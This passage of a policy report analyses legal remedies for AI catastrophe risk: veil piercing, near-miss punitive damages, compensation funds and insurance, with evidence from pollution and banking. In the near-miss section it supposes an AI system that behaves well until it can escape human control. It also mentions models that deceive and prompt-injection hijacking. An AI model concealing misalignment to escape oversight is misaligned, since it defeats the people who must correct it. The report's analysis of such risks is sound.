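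A second remedy is piercing the corporate veil, which means making a company's owners pay its debts. American courts sometimes do this when the owners mixed the company's money with their own, used the company for fraud or gave it too little capital. Arbel and colleagues want courts to tolerate little of this manipulation by A-corp owners.

Courts often do not hold a company's owner personally liable just because the company has too little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The defendant owned ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that this did not make him personally liable. A developer could similarly put each of its systems in a separate company and meet a low minimum insurance requirement.

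The threat of veil piercing can influence a developer even if courts pierce the veil only some of the time. A developer with $5 billion that had put its system in a $50 million entity would buy the basic regime if it expected courts to pierce the veil in about one in five cases. It would buy the comprehensive regime only if it had more assets of its own and was certain of losing them.

A third remedy is to make the company's officers personally liable, as employees already are for their own torts. An officer usually has much less money than the company but also bears little of the cost of its safety work.

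Suppose an officer with $20 million is deciding whether to replace the basic regime with the comprehensive one. The change would lower her chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.1%, which is worth $180,000 to her, but it would cost the company's shareholders a net $145 million. If she owns 0.05% of the shares, her part of that cost is $72,500 and she approves the change. If she is a founder with 1%, her part is $1.45 million and she rejects it.

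Officer liability may therefore work better on salaried safety executives than on founders. It has little effect on either if the company buys insurance for them, or promises to reimburse them and can still pay after the disaster. An officer who is liable only for risks she knew about has a reason not to ask for test results, unless the law makes her responsible for ordering specified tests.

### Punitive damages for near misses

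Weil proposes making developers pay for an enormous risk before the disaster happens. Some accidents do little harm but show that a system could have done much more harm. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes punitive damages in these "near-miss" cases, because nobody could enforce a judgment after a catastrophe.

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil discusses a drug company's AI system that reveals its misalignment without causing a catastrophe. The developer will probably reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it could escape human control, and then done far more damage. Ordinary compensation would cover only the small harm that occurred.

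Suppose that in Ramakrishnan's example a near miss is 20 times as likely as the catastrophe under each safety regime, and that the developer shuts the system down after a near miss. To charge the developer for the whole risk, a court would have to award $200 billion ÷ 20, or $10 billion, for each near miss. The developer cannot pay that either, but a smaller award can still change its precautions. The table uses $2 billion and leaves out compensation for the near miss itself.

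| Safety regime | Chance of a near miss | Developer's cost without punitive damages | Developer's cost with $2bn punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $100m | $900m |
| Basic, $10m | 20% | $60m | $460m |
| Advanced, $50m | 10% | $75m | $275m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 2% | $205m | $245m |

The developer now adopts the comprehensive regime because near misses are frequent enough, and the awards small enough, that it expects to pay them. Neither strict liability nor negligence alone could lead it to do so.

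American courts could not easily adopt this remedy. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that might have happened but didn't. He thinks legislation is a more likely route. A court would also need evidence of how the small accident was related to the larger risk. To get it, the developer or outside researchers would often have to find out why the system misbehaved. Since that evidence could add billions to an award, a developer would have a strong reason not to produce it.

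Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Suppose the developer could spend $30 million to patch the system's visible failures, which would eliminate near misses but leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. It would buy the patches and the basic regime for a total of $90 million, and the risk of catastrophe would go back up to 1%. Weil recognises this danger and would make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the harm in the case is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that a developer could reduce its liability only by taking precautions that reduce both the harm and that risk.

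A $2 billion award would also take 40% of the developer's assets, and a few such awards would bring the developer close to the point where it stops paying for any safety regime. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring the developer to rebuild its capital before releasing another system.

The remedy cannot help with disasters that come without warning. In a blog post for LawAI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. If the developer in the example expected no near misses, the punitive damages would add nothing to its costs, and its incentives would be the same as under the basic regime. Weil gives the example of a system that behaves well until it can escape human control. Detecting such a risk would probably depend on research into how the system works.

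## Models of compensation funds and insurance

A developer that cannot pay for a disaster leaves victims uncompensated and has too little reason to prevent it. Compensation funds and liability insurance compensate victims with money collected from many parties. Whether they also give developers enough reason to prevent disasters depends on how much less a developer pays when it makes its systems safer.

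### What a developer saves by being safer

Suppose ten developers each cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and a fund pays all the victims. The developers share the $1 billion cost equally, so each pays a levy of $100 million. If one of them cuts its own expected harm by $50 million, the fund's costs fall to $950 million and every developer's levy falls to $95 million. That developer saves $5 million, and its nine competitors save the other $45 million. Under full experience rating, where each developer pays for its own expected harm, the developer that reduced its harm would save the whole $50 million.

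A levy can also be partly experience rated. If a share r of the levy depends on the developer's own expected harm and n developers split the rest equally, cutting expected harm by D saves the developer rD + (1 − r)D/n. With ten developers, a $50 million reduction in expected harm and r at one half, the developer saves $27.5 million. If the precaution costs $20 million, the developer takes it only if r is more than one third.

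| How the fund gets its money | What the developer saves by cutting its harm by $50m |
|---|---|
| Taxpayers pay | $0 |
| Ten developers pay equal shares | $5m |
| Half the levy is experience rated | $27.5m |
| Equal shares, but the fund recovers 40% of the harm from a careless developer | $41m |
| The whole levy is experience rated | $50m |

A compensation fund can charge users instead of developers. If the charge is higher for riskier systems, a safer developer can attract customers or raise its price, so it still gains from its precautions. A uniform tax on each sale discourages use of all systems equally. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from such a tax, a fixed amount on each barrel of oil. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that national funds like this one do nothing to make companies more careful and are reasonable only alongside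 strict regulation.

The fourth row of the table shows the effect of letting a fund recover money from a careless developer. Suppose that skipping the $20 million precaution counts as careless and that the other nine developers are careful. The careless developer repays 40% of its $100 million of harm and also pays its $96 million share of what remains, for a total of $136 million. If it takes the precaution, it pays $95 million. But to recover money, the fund must prove carelessness, which brings back the expense of a lawsuit and the developer's reasons to avoid incriminating records. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, report that critics of no-fault schemes see little practical difference between ordinary litigation and a scheme that has to investigate fault.

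A fund's ability to recover its payments from the developer matters most when those payments replace the victims' right to sue. If victims can choose, those with strong evidence may still go to court, where they might win punitive damages. But if the fund pays quickly and in full, even these victims may prefer it, and the developer would then escape its ordinary liability unless the fund could take over their claims.

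### Setting an experience-rated levy

A developer's accident record is a good guide to its risk if it causes many small harms, but not if the risk comes from rare disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year, and a precaution would halve that chance. Over ten years, the developer would have about a 90% chance of a clean record without the precaution and a 95% chance with it. A fund that looked only at past accidents could hardly tell whether the developer had taken the precaution.

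The fund would therefore have to measure risk in advance, using test results, inspections and information about safeguards. It could lower a developer's levy only for work it can assess. Suppose a developer reduces expected harm by $50 million, with $30 million coming from monitoring that inspectors can verify and $20 million from research whose value they cannot judge. Its levy would fall by $30 million. An inspector with regular access to a developer could still learn more about its research than a court that examines the company once, years after an accident.

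Flat levies avoid these problems because they are simple and cheap to run. Erdélyi and Erdélyi still favour risk-based levies because these treat developers more fairly and do more to prevent carelessness.

### Charging everyone after an accident

A fund can collect its money after an accident instead of before. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion accident but can pay only $1 billion, and the law charges the other nine $1 billion each to cover the rest. Each developer then expects to lose $10 million a year from its own accidents and $90 million from those of the other nine, so it has a strong reason to watch its competitors.

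Whether it does so depends on who pays for the inspections. Suppose inspecting one developer costs $20 million a year and halves its risk, which saves each of the other nine developers $5 million, or $45 million in total. If the nine split the cost, each pays about $2.2 million. But none of them would pay $20 million alone to save $5 million, and each would prefer that the other eight pay, so if enough of them refuse, no inspection takes place.

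Small groups have less of this problem. If only two competitors had to cover the $9 billion, the inspection would save each of them $22.5 million, so either would be willing to pay for it alone. Few companies develop the most advanced AI, but they guard their secrets from each other, and competition law limits how closely they can cooperate.

In a 2025 paper, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed shared liability of this kind for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Trout thinks it would make the developers' common interest clearer but might not overcome free-riding. American nuclear operators already had to pay charges after an accident, Trout notes, but they formed an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident. A compulsory mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, could solve the free-riding problem by making every member contribute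 to inspections in advance. Members could also vote on how the mutual treats risky behaviour by other members.

Charging developers afterwards does little to encourage each one to take precautions. In the example, a developer that halves its own risk saves $5 million, the same as under a flat levy. Developers may also have to pay when the whole industry is in trouble, perhaps because customers have lost confidence in AI. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer to collect in advance partly for this reason.

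### Proposals for AI funds

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a compensation scheme modelled on the guarantee schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. It would mainly compensate victims who cannot win in court because nobody could have foreseen what the AI system did or the harm that followed. Membership would be compulsory, since a voluntary scheme would tend to attract the least reliable developers. The AI industry would pay all the costs through risk-based levies, and existing agencies would run separate funds for sectors such as health care and banking. A victim who accepted a payment would give up the right to sue.

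This design could discourage research into how systems fail. A developer that learns of a danger makes the resulting harm foreseeable, so it may have to pay for that harm under negligence law. If it never investigates, the fund is more likely to pay instead. A risk-based levy would correct this only if the administrators charged developers more for leaving important questions unstudied.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also change negligence law by adding the social benefit of AI, U, to the Hand formula. Omitting a precaution would then be careless only if the expected harm it would prevent exceeds its burden plus that benefit (P × L > B + U). In the earlier example, $2 million of monitoring prevented $5 million of expected harm. If a court set U at $4 million, skipping the monitoring would no longer be careless. Adding U makes sense if the precaution would deprive society of the benefit, as cancelling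 a release would, but it makes much less sense for monitoring, which leaves most of the benefit in place.

In a 2018 paper that Erdélyi and Erdélyi draw on, Tracy Pearl proposed a fund for people injured or killed in crashes of self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would both pay a sales tax to finance it. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, but members would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs. The tax would not reward manufacturers for making safer cars, so most of the fund's effect on oversight would come from these membership conditions.

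Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Pooling would help with research that benefits every developer, because no single company would have to pay for all of it.

### Sure payment and honest records

The most direct argument for a fund is that few people harmed by AI receive any compensation. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined responses to AI incidents and found compensation in only 65 (6.13%). AI companies paid in 53 of those. The figure doesn't show how many valid claims went unpaid, since some incidents cause no financial loss or physical injury, and confidential settlements may be missing from the count. Even so, a fund could pay many people who would struggle to prove which system harmed them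 or why.

A fund can also remove some of the reasons to hide evidence. In the earlier testing example, a developer could reduce expected harm from $5 million to $2.5 million by spending $1 million on a test and another $5 million on a fix if the test found a flaw. A strictly liable developer skipped the test when its records would help victims prove causation. If a fund paid every victim with or without that proof, the records wouldn't change the total paid. Under full experience rating, the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million in total if it tested and $5 million if it didn't, so it would test.

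If ten developers paid equal shares into the fund, testing would cost one of them $2.25 million and not testing would cost it $500,000. The flat levy removes the reason to hide test results, but also the financial reason to run the test.

These two advantages of a fund are hard to combine. The fund can raise the right developer's levy only if it knows whose system caused the harm. If it pays victims who cannot prove this, it has to divide the cost in some other way. It could accept weak evidence from victims and charge developers according to their measured risk, but then the quality of its inspections would matter even more.

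### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory liability insurance is the private counterpart of a compensation fund: the developer pays premiums to an insurer, which pays victims if the developer is liable. Unlike under a no-fault fund, victims must still prove liability. The main advantage for oversight is that the developer pays for the risk every year, even if it could never afford to compensate the victims of a disaster.

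In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and must buy $20 billion of cover at a price equal to the insurer's expected payout. The table adds up the premium, the safety spending and the expected loss of the developer's own assets. Its last column shows what happens if the insurer cannot measure the risk and charges $200 million whatever the developer does.

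| Safety regime | Yearly risk | Premium based on risk | Total cost with that premium | Total cost with a $200m premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $400m | $500m | $300m |
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $200m | $260m | $260m |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $100m | $175m | $275m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $20m | $225m | $405m |

Without insurance, this developer chooses the basic regime. Insurance priced by risk leads it to choose the advanced regime, but insurance at a fixed price does not change its choice. It would choose the comprehensive regime only with more than $32.5 billion of cover, but Trout estimates that private insurers can cover a single company for at most about $20 billion.

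Insurance can also make a developer less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, the developer could pay for $3 billion of harm from its own assets, so it would have a reason to prevent that harm. A policy that pays from the first dollar removes that reason unless the premium reflects the developer's precautions. Weil therefore proposes that the policy pay only once the developer's own assets are gone.

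Insurers have other ways to limit carelessness. They can make the policyholder pay part of each loss, inspect its operations and refuse cover to companies that lack certain safeguards. Insurers that cover hacking often require customers to log in with more than a password, and Trout suggests that an AI insurer could require protection against hidden instructions that hijack a model. Insurers also pay for research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes.

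### When insurance would make frontier AI safer

Trout asks when these efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the research.

The case for insurance is strongest for rare catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but outsiders have less influence, and company founders often underestimate unlikely disasters. Insurers also take large risks more seriously. They can price small, frequent claims roughly and wait for data, but losses from a catastrophe would be too large for that approach. Studies that Trout cites found that insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse but reduced severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks.

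An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. An insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid liability, for instance through lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Clear and strict liability leaves fewer ways to avoid liability without preventing harm. Under negligence, a single insurer covering the whole industry might even oppose research that raises the standard of care, because its other customers could then become liable for failing to meet it.

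Trout thinks a specialist insurer would do more to prevent accidents than a general one, and that a mutual insurer would do the most because its members benefit directly from fewer accidents. Trout also thinks a monopoly would help, because no competitor could use the safety research the insurer paid for and then charge lower premiums.

On this basis, Trout recommends requiring only a few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover. The policies could not exclude attacks using biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that would leave the parent's judgment unchecked. A broad requirement for $100 million of cover with many exclusions would achieve little.

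The main obstacle is the supply of insurance. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they didn't, require insurers to provide the cover jointly.

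Pricing is another serious difficulty. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers will struggle to measure how risky each AI company's technology is and will rely on facts such as the company's size and sector. Trout replies that even crude premiums can discourage developers from releasing too much too quickly, and that insurers can still insist on particular safeguards. Both points are sound, but a premium based on size does not fall when a developer learns why its model deceives people. Such insurance would encourage constraints and visible monitoring more than research.

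### Insurers' retreat from AI

According to Trout, brokers in late 2025 still expected ordinary policies to cover most of the harms AI had caused, such as false statements and copyright violations. Policies generally didn't mention AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Catastrophes were largely uninsured, because policies excluded causes such as the failure of critical infrastructure and capped the payment for each claim.

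Insurers were already writing AI exclusions into some ordinary policies in 2025, and Trout expected more to follow as losses grew. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 these exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, the latter of which cover mistakes in a company's services. However, the market has no common standard. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

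Much of this affects businesses that use AI more directly than it affects developers. A business without insurance has more reason to demand a safer model or a promise that the developer will pay for any harm. But it can reward a developer's precautions only if it can recognise them, and a business that loses its insurer may also lose the expert best able to help it do so.

Without insurance, a developer that can pay for the harm it causes still has a reason to prevent it, but no insurer inspects it. A developer that cannot pay is not inspected either, and has too little incentive to prevent harm. Requiring developers to insure when insurers refuse to sell them cover would amount to banning their activities. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that insurers' retreat will hold AI back even where insurance is voluntary,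 and proposes government measures to build a stronger insurance market.

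## Statistics on shielded companies, lenders and shareholders

Economic models predict that a company takes less care when someone else would pay part of the cost of an accident. Researchers have tested this prediction by studying what happened when a court or legislature changed who had to pay. Most of their evidence comes from bank failures and from toxic waste, which researchers can track because many American plants must report how much they release.

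### Leaving dangerous work to small firms

A large company that faces heavy liability can stop doing dangerous work itself and buy the product from a small firm with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in industries where workers may develop disease many years after exposure to a hazard. The delay gives a small firm time to pay out its profits and close before anyone sues.

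Ringleb and Wiggins linked a change in American liability rules in the early 1970s to a large rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. They concluded that companies may often shed hazardous work to protect their assets. But small firms may have entered these industries for other reasons, and because Ringleb and Wiggins counted firms rather than injuries, their data don't show whether the work became more dangerous after it moved to small firms.

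Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, measured harm more directly, using accidental releases of pollution. Many US states have their own laws on who pays to clean up toxic sites, but only some of these laws imposed strict liability. They found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but that the effect varied with firm size. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they may have specialised in riskier processes because they had less to lose.

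The overall reduction depends on the statistical model. States with serious pollution may be more likely to adopt strict liability, in which case a simple comparison would understate the rule's effect. An earlier version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reported a reduction only when the model accounted for this. It also found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so the riskier work may have moved to existing small firms.

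A large company can also protect its assets by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This doesn't prove that the layers caused the pollution, because companies may put the plants that were already dirtiest furthest from the parent.

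### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

A court ruling that changes many companies' liability at once gives better evidence, because the companies did not choose the change. The federal Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a toxic site and bill the polluter, or order the polluter to do the work. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a subsidiary. The law also makes the "operator" of a site liable, but it does not say when a parent company counts as the operator of its subsidiary's plant.

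Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution. Some held the parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, others if it actually controlled the subsidiary, and the rest only if they could pierce the corporate veil. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both control tests. A parent now pays only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself helped run the polluting plant. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and monitor its performance without becoming liable.

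Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If, for example, pollution had fallen by 10% at the unaffected plants and by only 4% at the affected ones, they would have attributed the gap of 6 percentage points to the ruling. The data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and the comparison allowed for differences between parents and between chemicals.

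In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. For subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, the increase was about 17%. The ruling could not have affected plants without a parent company, and pollution did not rise at those plants. Air and water pollution, which Superfund cleanups rarely target, did not clearly change.

Production and employment also stayed about the same, so higher output does not explain the increase in pollution. In Shavell's terms, the plants' level of care fell while their level of activity stayed about the same. Akey and Appel found that plants became about 15% to 35% less likely, depending on the estimate, to modify their equipment or production processes to reduce waste. They found no change in operating practices, such as better maintenance schedules and record-keeping.

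The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, as the judgment-proof model predicts. A parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay, so shielding the parent should have little effect on a financially healthy subsidiary. Pollution also rose more where the parent was close to financial distress, and where executives' pay gave them more to gain from risk. These comparisons between groups are less reliable than the main result, because the affected and unaffected plants within each group differed in other ways.

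The plants report their own emissions. An EPA audit found that their estimates were within 3% of the auditors' in most industries, and a company can be penalised for a false report but not for reporting high emissions. The EPA may also have pursued fewer subsidiaries that were close to insolvency after *Bestfoods*, which would have weakened the incentive further.

Other federal rules still governed how working plants handled their waste, so the 5% to 9% effect came from weakening one incentive among several. An AI developer that put a risky system in a separate company might respond more strongly if few other rules applied to it.

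### Texas drillers who had to buy cover

A bonding requirement addresses the judgment-proof problem by making a company buy a guarantee in advance from an insurer or another financial firm, which promises to pay for damage if the company doesn't.

According to the American Economic Association, Texas strengthened its requirement for oil and gas producers in 2001 by making them buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on each driller's finances and safety record, so a small driller with a poor record had to pay more than a large, safe one.

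Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their production fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower notes that this production's costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

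Unlike *Bestfoods*, the Texas law therefore affected both care and activity, which makes it harder to tell how much each driller's own precautions improved. If a careless driller closes and a careful one takes over its business, the industry becomes safer even though neither has changed its precautions.

A similar requirement for AI would probably also favour large companies. That would help only if they were more careful than small ones, as they were in Texas. Texas insurers could also rely on drillers' safety records, whereas accident records are a poor guide to the risk of rare AI disasters.

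### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

Legislators can also put more money at stake by making shareholders pay. Before the Great Depression, many US states imposed double liability on bank shareholders. If a bank failed, a shareholder could lose the price of the shares and also owe up to their par value, the amount printed on the share certificate. Someone who paid $100 for a share with a par value of $100 could lose $200.

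Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared banks in states with and without double liability. He found that the rule reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee that banks would remain stable in a widespread crisis.

*Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability fell into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders had extra liability.

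Neighbouring states could have had different economic problems, so Aldunate and colleagues also looked at nationally regulated banks, which followed the same rules everywhere. If a worse local economy explained the gap, these banks should have shown the same gap. The result held.

Aldunate and colleagues conclude that exposing shareholders to larger losses can reduce bank failure. But a lower distress rate doesn't prove that the banks took fewer risks. Depositors who expect shareholders to cover their losses have less reason to withdraw their money in a panic, which alone could keep a bank out of distress. They also have less reason to leave a risky bank, so extra liability can weaken the discipline depositors impose.

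Double liability would raise how much an AI company's owners could lose, but it would still leave most of the damage from a $200 billion disaster uncompensated. If the company's shares had a total par value of $5 billion, its shareholders would owe at most another $5 billion. For this liability to improve safety, shareholders would also need to influence the company's safety decisions, which is harder for an investor with a tiny holding in a large technology company than for a major shareholder in a small local bank.

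### Lenders who could be liable for their influence

Lenders can often influence a company more than small shareholders can, because they can attach conditions to a loan. Superfund exempts a lender from liability if it holds a polluted site as security for a loan and does not take part in managing the site. In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), a case about a lender to the bankrupt Swainsboro Print Works, the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals read this exemption narrowly. It held that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in the company's finances that it could influence how the company treated hazardous waste, even if it did not use that influence.

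The ruling applied in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, while several courts elsewhere required a lender to have actually taken part in running the site. In a later decision in the same case, *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993), the Southern District of Georgia wrote that the new standard had "stirred the financial community". The EPA tried to limit lenders' liability by issuing a rule, but another appeals court held that the agency had no power to do so.

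Congress settled the matter in 1996 with a law under which a lender is not liable merely because it could have influenced the borrower. The lender can write environmental conditions into a loan, inspect the site and require the borrower to deal with a leak. It becomes liable only if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or controls the site much as a manager would.

Economists had disagreed about whether making lenders liable would reduce pollution. One theory was that lenders would charge more interest to cover the expected cost, leaving the borrower's owners with less to lose in an accident. Suppose a company will earn $10 million and owes its lender $4 million, so its owners keep $6 million unless an accident bankrupts it. A precaution that costs $400,000 and makes an accident 10 percentage points less likely is worth $600,000 to them, so they buy it. If liability leads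 the lender to demand $7 million, the owners keep only $3 million. The precaution is then worth $300,000 to them, so they don't buy it.

The opposing theory was that a liable lender would monitor its borrowers and give the careful ones better terms. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon (2021) tested the two theories by comparing plants in the three *Fleet Factors* states with plants elsewhere, before and after the 1996 law. The data covered about 3,400 plants from 1992 to 1999.

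On-site pollution covered by Superfund rose by about 13% in the three states relative to the rest of the country. The share of plants breaking at least one hazardous-waste rule rose by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 11.9%. Production did not clearly change, and neither did air pollution, which Superfund doesn't cover. Employment rose by about 2%. Pollution increased more at companies that had borrowed heavily, were close to bankruptcy or already had large environmental liabilities, the companies a liable lender would have most reason to watch.

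The evidence that lenders had been watching borrowers is indirect, because Bellon observed only the borrowers' behavior. Only about 250 of the plants were in the three affected states, and anything else that changed there after 1996 could distort the comparison. Bellon checked 12 measures of the states' taxes, economies and public finances and found no such change. The result for rule-breaking is less robust than the one for pollution, since it reverses if the model leaves out national trends by industry and type of company.

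The 2021 version reported that plants became 37% less likely to change their processes to reduce waste. A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), reports a 14.7% fall in investment in pollution-reducing technology. It also explains more fully how lenders may have influenced borrowers. Lenders with more liability at stake offered worse loan terms, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less. These lenders may also have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans that had to be renewed more often.

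Charging polluting companies higher interest doesn't always reduce their emissions. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, studied banks after they became subject to government stress tests, which check whether a bank has enough capital to survive a crisis. The banks began charging polluting companies more, by about as much as if the companies' credit ratings had dropped one or two notches, but emissions did not fall. An insurer or investor that charges a risky AI developer more could have equally little effect, unless the developer can get a better price by improving its safety work and would save more than the improvements cost.

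### Whether liability for control discourages supervision

Arlen's theory implies that an employer may supervise less when supervision exposes it to more liability. There is little direct statistical evidence on whether employers do this, or on whether franchisors do. Franchisors, such as restaurant chains that license their names to independent owners, may be liable for those owners' wrongs if they control too much of the work. To find out, researchers would have to measure supervision before and after a change in the law, but companies seldom publish records of it.

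The *Bestfoods* ruling provides indirect evidence on whether the actual-control test kept parents from useful supervision. Under that test, a parent could reduce its risk by staying out of its subsidiary's daily business. Staying out gave a parent much less protection under the power-to-control test, because it still had the power to intervene. If the actual-control test had been discouraging useful supervision, *Bestfoods* should have helped in the regions that used it by making ordinary supervision legally safe. Pollution should have risen less there than in the power-to-control regions, or even fallen. Akey and Appel found similar increases in both.

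The 1996 lender law also made monitoring legally safer for lenders, but pollution still rose. In both cases, the parent or lender could supervise more freely but had much less reason to, and the weaker incentive seems to have mattered more.

These results don't refute Arlen's theory, which concerns monitoring that helps the authorities discover wrongs. The plants had to report their emissions whether or not a parent or lender monitored them. The *Fleet Factors* rule also gave lenders little opportunity to avoid liability by not monitoring, because it based liability on their capacity to influence the borrower. It is therefore closer to a rule that holds an AI developer liable for systems it has the right to control than to one that applies only when the developer uses that control.

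The 1996 law also protected lenders equally, whether or not they monitored borrowers' sites. Arlen and Kraakman's proposal would reduce liability only for a company that monitors and reports what it finds. Neither *Bestfoods* nor the lender law involved that kind of rule, so their results are a reason for caution about unconditional protection for AI developers, but not about safe harbours that require monitoring and reporting.

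### How far pollution controls resemble AI oversight

Pollution equipment is most comparable to constraints on an AI system. A plant that installs a better conveyor to prevent toxic spills pays a fixed cost to make a known harm less likely, much as a developer does when it adds a confirmation step before its agent spends money. The fall in process changes after *Bestfoods* and the 1996 law is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer shielded from liability would spend less on safeguards against dangers it already understands. The size of the effect could be quite different, because a safeguard may also please customers or make the system less useful to them, whereas waste buried behind a factory has neither effect on the factory's customers.

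These studies offer a weaker parallel for monitoring AI systems. Akey and Appel's category of operating practices includes record-keeping, which did not decline when parent companies gained protection. Such practices may continue because they are cheap and useful for running the plant anyway, as some logging is for an AI company. But Bellon's measure of rule-breaking, which includes poor labelling of waste and failure to train staff, increased when lenders gained protection. Together, the two studies don't show whether routine monitoring depends on liability.

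The two studies also cannot show whether liability discourages a company from measuring its own risks, because the plants they covered had to report their releases of listed chemicals every year and the law punished false reports. An AI developer often decides what to test and which results to keep. If liability led it to test less, a researcher using its published results might mistake the missing tests for an improvement in safety.

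Nothing in these studies corresponds to interpreting an AI system. A plant manager deciding whether to replace a leaking pipe already knows what is in the pipe and how to stop the leak. EPA scientists had also assessed the danger that many of the chemicals posed to human health, so the plant did not have to discover it. Ringleb and Wiggins studied hazards that take much longer to appear, but they counted the firms entering risky industries and did not measure what those firms tried to learn. Bellon used companies' research and development spending only as a control variable, and that spending covers new products as well as any research into hazards.

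## Experiments and statistics on changes in liability rules

The pollution studies compared companies that had more to lose from an accident with companies that had less. They did not compare strict liability with negligence, which is hard to do outside a laboratory because researchers can rarely see how much a company spends on safety. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2013), Angelova, Armantier and colleagues therefore had students play the part of the company.

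### Strict liability and negligence in the laboratory

In an experiment at the University of Jena in Germany, each student began with 40 tokens, worth about 17 euro cents each. In each of five rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would cost another student everything she had. The first student could spend one token to cut that chance to 1% for the round. The game then started again for five more rounds.

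Suppose the potential victim has 30 tokens. Without liability, spending a token on the precaution gains the student nothing. Under strict liability, it lowers the compensation she expects to pay by 4% × 30, or 1.2 tokens. Under negligence, it saves her 5% × 30, or 1.5 tokens, because a student who takes the precaution owes nothing if an accident happens. A purely selfish student would therefore never take the precaution without liability and would always take it under either rule.

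Students took the precaution 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between strict liability and negligence could easily be due to chance, since only 60 students faced each rule.

Liability made less difference than the theory predicted, largely because so many students were careful without it. Students who rated themselves as more selfish took fewer precautions when they faced no liability, but this pattern disappeared under both liability rules. If AI developers differ in the same way, liability will change the behavior of the least conscientious developers most.

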